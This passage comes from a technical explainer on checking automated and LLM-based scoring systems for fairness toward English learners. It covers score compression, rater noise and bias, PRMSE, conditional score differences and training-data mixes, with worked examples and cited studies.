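| Average | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Both groups have too many 1s. The ratio of the machine's standard deviation to the raters' measures this compression, and it is 0.85 for non-English learners and 0.87 for English learners. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also detects compression by comparing the two standard deviations. For unrounded scores from a model that minimises squared errors, the ratio should be about the square root of k, or 0.77 here. Rounding to whole scores adds noise, which widens the spread and makes compression harder to see.

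Counting top and bottom scores can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. In this example, the raters gave English learners 60 top scores and the machine gave them 55, but only 39 answers received a 2 from both. The machine gave lower scores to the other 21 answers that raters had scored 2, and gave top scores to 16 answers that raters had scored 1.

Compression is easiest to see in the signed error at each human score. In both groups, this error is +0.45 for answers that raters scored 0, +0.05 for those they scored 1 and −0.35 for those they scored 2. Retraining has compressed the scores if the errors fall from positive to negative like this and do so more steeply than before. If the gap narrows but these errors stay the same in the advantaged group, something other than compression narrowed it.

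Rangel and Davalos found the same pattern when they asked 18 open-weight language models to score 1,000 essays by American students from 1 to 6. The models received the rubric but no scored examples. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores and 85% of the raters', and the median model's spread was 0.62 times the raters'. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays the raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays the raters had scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 compressed its scores toward the middle of the scale like the rest, even though its overall signed error was only −0.01.

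Between those two extremes, human scores differed by five points and machine scores by 1.85, or 0.37 machine points per human point. At that rate, the 0.52-point gap in human scores for Ch'ng and Chua's essays would shrink to about 0.19 in machine scores without any change in how the model treated English learners.

Developers can stretch compressed scores back out, but this doesn't add information. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set new cut-offs between scores for the best model. The model then identified 53% of the 5s and 6s, up from 9%, but the share of essays with an error of two points or more also rose, from 6.6% to 19.6%. So a normal-looking histogram is reassuring only if the scores also agree well with the raters' scores. A combination of three models' scores and essay length did much better, identifying 71% of the 5s and 6s with errors of two points or more on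 3.2% of essays, but Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to make consequential decisions.

### GPT-4o's missing sixes

A scoring model that gives too few top scores lowers the average most for the group that earned the most of them. Suppose raters give a 6 to 15% of one group's essays and 5% of another's, and the model turns every 6 into a 5. The first group's average falls by 0.15 points and the second's by 0.05, so the gap narrows by 0.10 points even though no essay is scored more accurately.

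In 2024, the ETS researchers Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, human raters had given 732 of the essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave a 6 to three. GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 for the raters. Asian American students, who had the highest average from the raters, averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the raters, a difference of about 1.1 points. GPT-4o's averages for White, Black and Hispanic students were each about 0.9 points lower than the raters'.

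Johnson and Zhang did not know why Asian American students lost more. The outlet's reporter, Jill Barshay, suggested that the shortage of 6s might be the reason, and the size of the effect is consistent with that. Asian American students averaged 0.6 points above the overall average in human scores and 0.4 points above it in machine scores. A general drop in scores combined with a k of about two-thirds would produce both figures.

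Compression is probably not the whole explanation. Black and Hispanic students had lower human averages than White students in the essays that Badola and colleagues used. If the same was true here, compression alone would have lowered their scores less than it lowered White students' scores, but all three groups' scores fell by about the same amount. GPT-4o also scored without seeing any graded examples, so its scores cannot be bunched around an average learned from human-scored training essays. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* similarly reports that ChatGPT gave more scores near the average than human raters did.

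### Comparing students with the same human score

Loukina and colleagues use what they call the conditional score difference to compare people with the same human score. They first use regression to predict each answer's error from its human score alone. They then add the speaker's native language and calculate how much more of the variation in errors the regression explains. If a model only compresses scores and ignores group membership, this increase should be close to zero, because the human score already accounts for the pattern of errors.

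Their results for a working speech-scoring system show why this check should accompany the ordinary signed error. German speakers' signed error was 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers', which suggests under-scoring. But among speakers with the same human score, German speakers' signed error was 0.16 points higher. German speakers had more high scores, which the system pulled down, and this hid the fact that it favoured them over Spanish speakers with the same human score.

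Loukina and colleagues also trained a separate model for each native language. Overall signed errors no longer differed significantly between groups, but the share of error variation explained by the conditional difference rose from 6.2% to 13.5%. Each model had pulled scores towards its own group's average, as in the calculation above, where equally good answers got 1.48 and 1.68. When Loukina and colleagues instead removed the speech features that differed most between groups at the same human score, that share fell from 6.2% to 3.0%, and the correlation with human scores fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

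In these results, Loukina and colleagues treat the human score as the speaker's real level, which they say is for simplicity. But a single human score depends partly on chance, because another rater might have given a different one. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, therefore define fairness in terms of the true score, the average an answer would get from all possible raters. Under their main definition, a machine is fair if answers with the same true score get the same average machine score in every group.

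Replacing the true score with one rater's score can make a fair machine look biased. Consider answers that raters scored 2. Some deserved it, and others were slightly weaker answers that happened to meet a generous rater. English learners have more weak answers, so a larger share of their 2s will be lucky ones. If the human scores have the same reliability in both groups, the average true score among answers with a given human score is approximately

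(1 − reliability) × group's human average + reliability × human score

Reliability is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects true differences. Among answers with the same human score, the two groups' true scores differ on average by (1 − reliability) × the gap between the groups' average human scores. With a reliability of 0.80 and a gap of 0.50, the difference is 0.10 points. A machine that gave every answer its exact true score would therefore seem to under-score English learners by 0.10 points relative to the other group at every human score level.

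In Loukina and colleagues' data, two raters' scores correlated at 0.66, and the gap in human scores between German and Japanese speakers was 1.06. Even a perfect machine would show a difference of about (1 − 0.66) × 1.06 = 0.36 points between German and Japanese speakers with the same human score. The real system's difference was 0.49, so rater noise could account for a large part of it. Selecting samples with the same human scores in every group does not remove the problem, because the selection uses the same noisy scores.

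To correct for the noise, the evaluator needs a sample of answers that two raters have scored independently. RSMTool estimates the variance of rater error as half the average squared difference between the two ratings. If the raters agree on 80% of the answers and differ by one point on the rest, the error variance is 0.10. With a variance of 0.56 for the human scores, the reliability is 1 − 0.10/0.56, or 0.82, and a fair machine would show a conditional difference of about 0.09 on this question. When the old and new models score the same answers, subtracting one model's conditional difference from the other's removes most of this false difference, unless the amount of compression has also changed.

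Johnson and McCaffrey also define fairness in the reverse direction, requiring that answers with the same machine score have the same average true score in every group. Compression violates this requirement even when the model ignores group membership. In the invented example, the answers that the machine scored 1 had an average human score of 1.09 for non-English learners and 0.75 for English learners. A teacher who took those equal machine scores to mean equal understanding would overestimate what many of the English learners understood and might not give them the help they need.

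### Adding top-scoring answers from English learners

Wang and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, in which a model widens the gap found in human scores because its training data include too few strong answers from English learners. On the California science test, a median of 3.76% of English learners' answers earned a 2, and such answers made up less than 1% of all answers. Training usually weights every answer equally, so these few have almost no influence on the model's cutoff between a 1 and a 2.

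Their method, BRIDGE, creates more high-scoring answers that read like those of English learners. GPT-4o takes the scientific content of a top-scoring answer by a student who is not an English learner and rewrites it using the language patterns in a real English learner's answer. For the spoon question, it might produce "The two spoon is same temperature but metal take the heat from your hand more fast," which would enter the training data with a score of 2. A second model, trained to distinguish real answers from synthetic ones, then discards those that look artificial.

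The experiment used five questions with about 200,000 answers each, including about 30,000 from English learners. To imitate a new question, Wang and colleagues trained BERT on only 1% of the training pool. By their figures, that is about 1,400 answers per question, including roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring answers from English learners. They then tried four ways of adding 20 more of these top-scoring English-learner answers: real answers from the unused part of the pool, exact copies of those already in the training set (oversampling), GPT-4o's paraphrases of those already in the training set, and BRIDGE's synthetic answers. They trained every version with ten random seeds and tested it on the same large set of real answers.

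They measured the excess gap, which is the machine gap minus the human gap, and bias amplification, which applies the same idea to top scores. For each group, let FP be the share of all its answers that wrongly get a 2 from the machine, and FN the share that deserve a 2 but do not get one. (The error rates in the previous section had different denominators.) The machine's 2s consist of correct 2s plus false positives, and the raters' 2s consist of the same correct 2s plus false negatives. Subtracting gives

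machine's share of 2s − raters' share of 2s = FP − FN

Bias amplification is the difference between the groups in the machine's share of 2s, minus the same difference in the raters' share. With N for non-English learners and E for English learners, it is therefore

(FP_N − FN_N) − (FP_E − FN_E) = (FP_N − FP_E) + (FN_E − FN_N)

It is positive when non-English learners more often receive undeserved 2s, or English learners more often miss 2s they deserved, unless opposite errors cancel this out. Each cell below gives the average excess gap, then the average bias amplification.

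| Question | No added answers | Real answers | Oversampling | Paraphrasing | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 / 0.010 | 0.010 / 0.003 | 0.028 / 0.011 | 0.027 / 0.008 | 0.008 / −0.001 |
| 2 | 0.013 / 0.013 | 0.012 / 0.009 | 0.015 / 0.012 | 0.016 / 0.013 | 0.009 / 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.003 / 0.007 | −0.003 / 0.003 | −0.001 / 0.004 | 0.003 / 0.008 | −0.004 / 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.014 / 0.016 | 0.011 / 0.017 | 0.017 / 0.020 | 0.018 / 0.022 | 0.013 / 0.017 |
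| 5 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.012 / 0.013 | 0.011 / 0.012 | 0.019 / 0.014 | 0.001 / 0.005 |

Without added answers, the models increased the difference in top scores on all five questions, by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. Compression would have reduced the difference, so something else caused the increase, probably the models treating English learners' language as a sign of weaker work.

The clearest improvement is on the first question, where BRIDGE cut the excess gap from 0.028 to 0.008 and accuracy stayed at 90.2%. That reduction is about three standard errors across the ten seeds. Adding real answers reduced the gap nearly as much, and the difference between the two methods is well within the noise. Oversampling also added 20 answers scored 2 but didn't change the gap on this question, so a larger share of 2s in the training data was not enough to produce the improvement without new content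 or wording.

The evidence is weaker on the fourth and fifth questions. On the fourth, bias amplification rose slightly with BRIDGE, from 0.0156 to 0.0170, and by the same amount with real answers, but the variation between seeds is large enough to explain either rise. On the fifth, Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant reduction (p < 0.01). Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the fall in amplification is only about two standard errors if the runs are independent, so the result may depend on how they paired the seeds.

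They also do not report errors separately for the two groups, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Suppose that before the change, 4% of non-English learners' answers wrongly got a 2 and 4% deserved a 2 but did not get one, while the figures for English learners were 1% and 2%. Bias amplification is then 0.01. It falls to zero if the model misses half as many of the 2s that English learners deserve, or if it gives them twice as many undeserved 2s. It also falls to zero if non-English learners' false positives fall to 3.5% and their false negatives rise to 4.5%. In that case, non-English learners get fewer top scores, English learners gain nothing, and accuracy does not change.

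On the first question, if non-English learners had lost points only on correctly scored answers, overall accuracy would have fallen further than it did. The same was true of Guo and colleagues' balanced model. BRIDGE also removed no non-English learners' answers from the training set, so English learners' scores more likely rose. Publishing false positives and false negatives for each group would show whether they rose on the answers that deserved higher scores.

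### Training on matched essays from both groups

Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, tried to reduce under-scoring of strong essays by people writing in English as a second language (ESL). They combined two public collections into 30,778 essays and converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 1. Their training method compares three essays at a time. It moves the model's internal representation of one essay closer to its representation of an essay from the other group with nearly the same score, and further from its representation of an essay whose score differs by at least 0.20. A final stage trains the model to predict scores from these representations.

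Among essays with human scores above 0.8, the ordinary model's signed error was 0.103 higher for native speakers than for ESL writers. The new method reduced this difference to 0.062, and QWK rose from 0.728 to 0.756. Giving ESL essays about 6.5 times as much weight in training, which resembles changing the training mix, reduced the difference only to 0.094. Penalising the model for encoding group membership reduced it to 0.071, but QWK fell to 0.701.

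The successful method also lowered scores by about 0.03 overall. If scores for strong native speakers' essays fell by that amount, scores for strong ESL essays rose by only about 0.01, and the native speakers' lower scores account for roughly three-quarters of the 0.041 improvement. The shift may have been smaller at the top of the scale, in which case strong ESL essays' scores rose more. Fan and Yun report that the difference between the groups' errors shrank at all four score thresholds, from 0.70 to 0.85, but they do not give each group's own error at any threshold.

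Fan and Yun describe 214 ESL essays that the old model had under-scored and the new one raised by more than 0.05. These had longer sentences and more subordinate clauses than the average ESL essay, so the old model may have penalized complex sentences as if they were errors. But Fan and Yun selected these essays because their scores had risen, so the sample doesn't show how scores changed for strong ESL essays on average. The two collections also had separate scoring systems, and one contained only English learners' essays, so a rescaled score of 0.8 may not represent the same quality in both. Part of the remaining difference of 0.062 could therefore come from the human scores.

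## Checking whether the human scores are a fair yardstick

In interpreting every signed error so far, we have assumed that the human scores are right on average for each group. If raters give English learners less than their answers deserve, a model that agrees perfectly with the raters will under-score them too, yet its signed error will be zero.

An answer deserves the score it would get from a rater who applies only the rubric's criteria. On the spoon question, "Metal take the heat from your hand more fast" deserves 1 point, whatever the rater thinks of the grammar.

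### Rater noise and rater bias

Large tests use hundreds or even thousands of raters, and as Palermo (2022) describes, some of them give higher or lower scores than the scoring criteria warrant. Some of these errors are random, as when one rater overlooks an idea and another reads too much into a vague phrase. Random errors largely cancel out across many answers. If a fifth of 300 English learners' answers are scored one point too high or too low, with both equally likely, the group's average typically moves by only about 0.026 points.

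Rater bias is systematic, so scoring more answers does not remove it. If raters take a point off one in ten of English learners' answers because of grammar, the group's average falls by 0.10.

Noise can shift the averages slightly because errors at the ends of the scale can go in only one direction. Suppose raters get a tenth of all answers wrong by one point. If 45% of English learners' answers deserve a 0 and 15% deserve a 2, the group's average rises by 0.03 points. If 20% of other students' answers deserve a 0 and 40% deserve a 2, their average falls by 0.02. The gap in human scores is then 0.05 points too narrow, even though no rater has treated the groups differently.

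Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to Evaluate Automated Scoring Systems in the Presence of Label Noise*, review evidence that systematic errors in human scores affect learning algorithms much more than random errors do. A model can learn a grammar penalty because an answer's grammar predicts it, whereas nothing in the answer predicts a random error. In *Computational Psychometrics for Digital-First Assessments*, LaFlair and colleagues warn that a model will probably reflect its raters' biases. Adding more answers from English learners won't fix this if the same raters score them, because the model will get more examples of the same penalty.

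### How rater bias can reverse the verdict

In the earlier question with a human gap of 0.50, raters gave English learners an average of 0.70 and other students 1.20. Suppose the other students' scores are right but English learners' answers deserve an average of 0.80. An old model reproduces the raters' averages exactly. After retraining, English learners' average rises to 0.78 and the other students' average stays at 1.20.

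Measured against the raters, the new model over-scores English learners by 0.08. But the error that matters is the difference from what the answers deserve:

true error = signed error + (human average − deserved average)

This is 0 − 0.10 = −0.10 for the old model and 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02 for the new one. The machine gap of 0.42 is narrower than the human gap but much closer to the deserved gap of 0.40.

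If the raters were lenient to English learners, the same retraining makes the scoring worse:

| Average that English learners' answers deserve | Deserved gap | True error, old model | True error, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (raters too harsh) | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.70 (raters right) | 0.50 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 0.60 (raters too lenient) | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.18 |

The new model is better if the answers deserve an average score above 0.74, the midpoint between the two models' averages. That would be true if the raters were too harsh by more than 0.04 points. Guo and colleagues compared their natural and balanced mixes with the human gap of 0.490, and the midpoint between the two mixes' gaps is about 0.42. The balanced mix therefore made the scoring more equal if the raters under-scored English learners by more than about 0.07 points relative to other students, or one point on every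 fourteenth answer.

Raters may also be too generous to the advantaged group, for instance by giving fluent but vague answers the benefit of the doubt. If raters give students who are not English learners an average of 1.20 when their answers deserve 1.15, a model that lowers their average to 1.15 will seem to under-score them even though its average is correct.

Comparisons between scoring systems have the same weakness. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that a traditional scoring model and large language models both differed from human scores for English learners, and that the traditional model had larger overall gaps. Those larger gaps show that the traditional model is less fair only if the human scores are themselves fair.

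### What a second rating can show

The cheapest check is to have a second rater score some answers independently. Testing programmes usually do this for 10% to 20% of answers, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*. The two sets of scores give an estimate of rater noise. Casabianca and colleagues recommend comparing the raters' agreement within each group with their overall agreement. Lower agreement on English learners' answers would mean that the human scores are less precise for those students.

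A second rating can also expose individual raters who treat a group differently than their colleagues do. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* describes a way to identify such examiners in a British medical exam that has two examiners at each station. But if every rater takes a point off for "more fast", their agreement looks like evidence of good scoring. Loukina and colleagues had many raters score their speech data, never let one rater score the same speaker twice, and monitored the raters with answers whose scores were already known. They still acknowledged that the human scores might contain bias that the model would learn.

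Those answers with known scores, which Palermo calls validity responses, are a stronger check because experts set the scores in advance. An evaluator could mix in validity responses from both groups and see whether raters disagree with the experts more often on the English learners' answers. This comparison reveals a bias among the raters if the experts do not share it.

### Proportional reduction in mean squared error

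Double-scored answers also make it possible to estimate how well a model predicts an answer's true score, which is free of rater error. The measure is the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between machine score and error-free score) / (variance of error-free scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction. At 0, the model does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe the error-free scores, but the evaluator can estimate both quantities by subtracting the variance of rater error from the observed figures. Suppose human scores have a variance of 0.56, rater error accounts for 0.10 of it, and the mean squared difference between machine and human scores is 0.22. Then

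PRMSE = 1 − (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.56 − 0.10) ≈ 0.74

Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 0.22/0.56, or 0.61, and the model would take the blame for the raters' noise.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known error-free scores. When they compared one system with raters of varying consistency, the uncorrected measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. PRMSE is therefore useful for comparing a model's accuracy between groups when raters score one group less consistently. However, they recommend at least 1,000 double-scored responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters agree well. Few programmes have that many from English learners on a new question. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) add that no minimum PRMSE for putting a model into use is widely accepted.

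PRMSE cannot detect a bias that raters share, because it assumes that their errors average zero. If all possible raters would under-score English learners by 0.10, the "error-free" score would also be 0.10 too low. In the example, the new model could then get a lower PRMSE than the old one because its scores are closer to what the answers deserve. Johnson and McCaffrey state the same assumption in their definitions of fairness, which treat randomly assigned human ratings as fair.

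### Comparison with an outside measure

An evaluator can look for shared bias by comparing the human scores with scores on another test of the same skill. If raters under-score English learners, English learners with a given human score should do better on the other test than other students with the same human score.

In *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners* (2024), Wilson and Huang used two outside tests to check human and machine scores for writing by 2,829 students in grades 3 to 5. The machine scores came from MI Write, an automated system for classrooms. One test was a writing test designed for English learners, and the other was a state writing test for all students. For English learners, the machine scores predicted both results about as well as the human scores did. But on the state test, both human and machine scores were less closely related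 to English learners' results than to other students' results. Wilson and Huang concluded that MI Write was not uniquely biased but reproduced the biases of human scoring.

Wilson and Huang's result fits the argument that models inherit bias from raters, but it does not show that the raters' scores were too low. Newsom (2025), in course slides on psychological measurement, distinguishes predictive bias, where scores predict an outcome better for one group, from construct bias, where groups with the same average true score get different observed scores. Wilson and Huang found predictive bias. Human scores may have predicted the state test less well for English learners because the raters were harsh or inconsistent, or because the state test measured English learners' writing poorly. Zhang and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Automated Writing Evaluation in Predicting English Language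 Arts Proficiency*, leave the same question open for older students. They found that MI Write was less consistently accurate at classifying English learners as proficient.

*Evaluation of Student Writing Performance in Grades 1–6* (Reed, Chan and Ma, 2021) provides evidence on the direction of the errors. It covers about 2,060 students in the Marshalltown, Iowa, school district, 37% of them English learners, who wrote in response to three prompts during one school year. The students' teachers and trained raters from a university reading centre, who did not know the students, scored the writing from 1 to 4. In grades 3 to 6, English learners scored 15 to 26 points lower on the state's English test than other students with the same average score from the outside raters, after adjustment for free or reduced-price lunches and special education.

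Under-scoring by the raters would have produced the opposite pattern, but the result is weak evidence of leniency. One rubric point corresponded to 25 to 36 points on the state test, so leniency alone would have to add about 0.45 to 0.73 rubric points to explain the difference, which is a lot on a four-point scale. Rater noise explains some of it, since English learners who share a score with other students tend to have slightly lower true scores. The state's English result also covers more than essay writing, and Reed and colleagues suspect that the state's calculation disadvantages English learners. Because software scored the state's essays, the outside measure may also contain the kind of error the evaluator is trying to find.

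The pattern was less consistent among older students in Council Bluffs, another Iowa district. In *Evaluation of Student Writing Performance in Grades 7-11*, Reed, Ma and Chan (2021) found that English learners had significantly lower state results than other students with the same human writing score only in grades 7 and 11. Matta, Mercer and Keller-Margulis (2023) also had reason to doubt the outside test. They found no evidence of bias in automated scores, but groups of students with the same automated score differed on the overall state test three years later. The groups did not differ on its essay section, so Matta and colleagues suspected the multiple-choice questions on revising and editing.

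For the spoon question, a science test in the student's first language would be a better outside measure than another test in English, because it would not repeat the language penalty. Even then, a student may know more about heat conduction than the answer shows, and the rater can only score the answer.

### Re-scoring without group cues

The most direct check is to have experts re-score the same answers without knowing who wrote them. Hiding names, schools and English-learner status is easy, and the Marshalltown results suggest how much difference it makes. The table shows English learners' odds of getting a higher rather than a lower score, relative to other students of the same grade, lunch status and special-education status, with 1 meaning equal odds.

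| Part of the rubric | Raters who did not know the students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Development | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Organization | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Language, grades 3–6 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

In scoring focus, teachers were harsher on English learners than scorers who did not know the students, by about two standard errors if the two estimates are independent. Teachers were also harsher on focus, by a similar proportion, for students who received free or reduced-price lunches or special education, so the difference was not specific to English learners. On organization and language, whether the scorer knew the student made almost no difference.

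Most of the gap therefore remained when the raters did not know the students. This alone does not show bias, because a writing test partly measures command of English. But the outside raters could still see the students' English and may have let it affect their scores for focus or organization.

An experiment can rule out real differences in quality by giving all graders the same work. In *Roles of socioeconomic status, ethnicity and teacher beliefs in academic grading*, teachers saw one of four pupil profiles and then the same piece of handwriting, supposedly by that pupil. They graded it from 1 to 10 and counted its errors. Any difference in average grades beyond chance must come from the profiles. But this design tests how graders react to a profile, whereas raters on a large test usually see only the answer.

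To test how experts react to the language, an evaluator can have an editor correct the grammar and spelling without changing the science. The spoon answer becomes "Metal takes the heat from your hand faster, so it feels cold." One group of experts scores the originals and another scores the corrected versions, and each expert sees answers from both the minority and the advantaged group. If the corrected versions get higher scores, the language was lowering the scores. The editor must not make a vague idea clearer, since that would change the score the answer deserves. The method doesn't work for a writing test, where the corrections would remove part of the skill being measured.

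The experts need to re-score both groups, because they may be stricter or more lenient than the original raters. In the autumn round in Marshalltown, teachers gave sixth-graders an average of 2.59 for focus, while outside raters gave them 2.00. An evaluator who had re-scored only the English learners could have mistaken a general difference in strictness for bias.

Suppose the experts give 300 corrected answers by English learners an average score of 0.80, compared with 0.70 from the original raters. For the other students, the experts agree with the raters' average of 1.20. If 15% of the English learners' scores rose by a point and 5% fell by a point, the 95% confidence interval for how much the raters under-scored them runs from about 0.05 to 0.15. The retrained model is the better one if the raters under-scored by more than 0.04. The whole interval is above that threshold, so the model's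 apparent over-scoring was an improvement. With only 40 re-scored answers, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.24, and the evaluator could not tell which model was closer to the scores the English learners' answers deserved.

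## Finding out why the added data moved each group's scores

Once an evaluator has found which group's scores moved and whether they became more accurate, the developers still need to know why, because different causes need different fixes. If the model has learned to read English learners' wording, collecting more of their answers is probably worthwhile. If other students lost points because their answers were dropped from the training set, the developers should put them back. Scores can also move because the added answers have low human scores, because one model cannot fit both groups, or because the added scores or texts contain errors.

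### Which errors more data can reduce

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided each group's prediction error into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. In scoring, it includes the raters' inconsistency. To define the other two parts, imagine training many models, each on a fresh sample of data, and averaging their predictions for every case. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error of that average prediction compared with the best possible one. Variance measures how far the individual models' predictions scatter around their average. For squared errors,

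group's error = noise + bias + variance

More data of the same kind mainly reduces variance. Reducing bias usually takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes more information about each case.

Chen and colleagues tested this on census records of 32,561 people, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40%. But their fitted curves suggested that even with unlimited data, false negative rates would still differ by about 0.04 and false positive rates by 0.08. For predicted book ratings, they estimated that sampling more reviews of books written by the less represented gender might eliminate the difference in error.

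An evaluator can apply the same method by retraining the old and new models on several random resamples of their training answers. Suppose the mean squared error on English learners' answers falls from 0.50 with the old model to 0.36 with the new one, and the part due to variance falls from 0.12 to 0.05. The noise is the same for both models because they score the same test answers. Lower variance therefore accounts for 0.07 of the 0.14 improvement, and lower bias accounts for the rest.

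Lower variance makes scores more accurate but does not move a group's average score over many training runs, because the scatter around the average prediction cancels out. If a group's average moves in run after run, the new data has changed what the models learn.

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) later used a general version of this decomposition to study image classifiers trained to be fair. The original analysis assumed that new data would come from the same population as the old, an assumption that fails when developers add answers from only one group.

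### How far one group's answers help the other

In Chen and colleagues' learning curves, a group's error depends only on the number of examples from that group. Rolf and colleagues' 2021 formula adds a term for the total number of examples, since one group's data may help another.

They illustrate the two terms with a simple linear model in which each feature of an answer has the same weight for both groups, but one group's scores are higher by a constant. Answers from both groups help the model learn the weights, while only a group's own answers show how large its constant is. The part of the error that comes from estimating the constant is inversely proportional to the group's number of answers, so going from 30 English learners' answers to 100 cuts it by 70%.

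The formula also gives the mix with the lowest overall error. Each group's best share is proportional to

(group's share of the population × a)^(1/(p + 1))

where a and p are the constants in the formula's first term. If English learners are 15% of students, a is the same for both groups, and p is 0.5, they should write about 24% of the training answers. If a is twice as large for English learners, the figure is 33%. So even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy may want more English learners than the natural mix contains, though fewer than half. In practice, the constants are hard to estimate. When Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 2,500 book reviews per genre to plan a training set of 40,000, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten draws.

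Alloula and colleagues suggest why the mix of groups matters much more in some cases than in others. They measured the distance between a model's internal representations of two groups' examples that have the same correct answer, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate). If the representations overlap, the model learns much the same thing from either group's examples. In one test, a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Its accuracy on digits above or below 5 fell sharply when those digits were scarce in training, but changing the mix of red and green digits made almost no difference. The distance between the high and low digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colours.

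Across the researchers' image and text datasets, groups that were more separate were also more sensitive to the mix of training data. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers trained the whole model. Three better-known factors did not consistently predict sensitivity: how scarce a group was in the original data, how poorly the model initially handled it, and how unevenly its correct answers were distributed.

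English learners' answers are probably distinct enough for the mix of training data to matter. Wang and colleagues' classifier picked out the English learner's answer 80% of the time, which implies a distance of at least 0.37. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and methods.

### Wording that the model used to misread

If the new model has learned to interpret English learners' wording, their scores should rise mostly on answers that express correct science in unusual English. The evaluator can test this with the corrected answers from the check on human scores. For example, both models score "Metal take the heat from your hand more fast" and the version with its grammar corrected. If the old model gives corrected answers an average of 0.30 points more than the originals and the new model gives them only 0.10 more, the penalty for grammar has shrunk by two-thirds.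 The new model should still give a 0 to answers with similar grammar but wrong science. If it doesn't, it may just have become more lenient.

Some of the clearest evidence that added data can help one group without harming others comes from face recognition. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, trained models to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They started with photographs from one racial group, then added more from either the same group or another, and repeated this with three datasets and three kinds of model. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a pair showing the same person gets a higher similarity score than a pair showing two different people.

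Every group's AUC rose, whichever group's photographs the researchers added. Adding photographs from the group with the lowest AUC helped that group most and narrowed the gap. In the largest dataset, though, photographs labelled African or Caucasian improved results for Asian and Indian faces more than photographs labelled Asian or Indian did. Adding Caucasian photographs widened the gap, even when the original training set contained none, because the group with the highest AUC improved further.

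These results support adding data over replacing it. But AUC, like the ROC curve, depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it cannot show whether a scoring model has become stricter.

Other studies found that representation mattered much less. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), removing the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely barely changed the difference between the groups' true positive rates on most datasets, and on two the difference shrank slightly. The effect was larger on a dataset where the disadvantaged group had supplied nearly half of the training examples.

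*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) compared writers with 11 first languages who took the TOEFL, an English test. The model was trained on 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers. Among essays in the same official score band, it scored Korean speakers' work lower than average and Spanish speakers' work higher. Across all 11 languages, the correlation between a language's number of training essays and its difference from the average was −0.43, which was not significant (p = 0.183). With only 11 groups, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.60 to be significant, so a moderate effect is still possible. The study also compared different groups under one training set, which is weaker evidence than comparing the same group before and after retraining.

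### Answers that dropped out of the training set

If results from the replacement and addition arms suggest displacement (the loss of the advantaged group's answers from the training set), that group's scores should fall most on the kinds of answers that became rare. For example, if only three of the original training answers explained the cold spoon with "free electrons", and all three were among the 70 removed, the new model may give such answers a 0. The evaluator can repeat the replacement, removing a different random 70 each time, and check whether scores fall most on the kinds of answers each removal made rare.

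Which examples remain in the training data can matter as much as how many. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) describes a face-recognition experiment that kept either the most or the least representative half of the people in an ethnic group. For African faces, this choice changed performance by nearly three percentage points. In automated scoring, Schaller and colleagues (2024) trained models on skewed sets of German students' essays and found very low accuracy for students outside those sets.

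The effect of replacement can also differ between groups. In Rolf and colleagues' fitted results for photographs of skin lesions, images of older patients improved predictions for younger patients, but images of younger patients barely improved predictions for older ones.

The advantaged group loses influence even when developers only add answers and remove none. Wang and colleagues show that each group's contribution to a model's adjustments during training is proportional to its share of the data. If 100 English learners' answers sit beside 170 from other students, the other students' share is 63%, down from 85% in the baseline. To test whether this loss of influence lowered the advantaged group's scores, developers can give each English learner's answer a weight of 0.3 in training. This returns the groups' influence to 85% and 15%, while the model still trains on all 270 answers. If the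 advantaged group's scores recover, they had fallen because of the change in influence and not because the model lacked examples of their work. The weighting also restores the original average score in the training data, which can affect the results too.

### Lower scores in the training data

In the earlier question where human scores averaged 1.20 for non-English learners and 0.70 for English learners, the training average was 1.125 with 15% English learners. With 50%, it is 0.95. By the compression formula, a model with k = 0.6 gives

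| Share of English learners in training | Training average | Machine average, non-English learners | Machine average, English learners | Machine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.125 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
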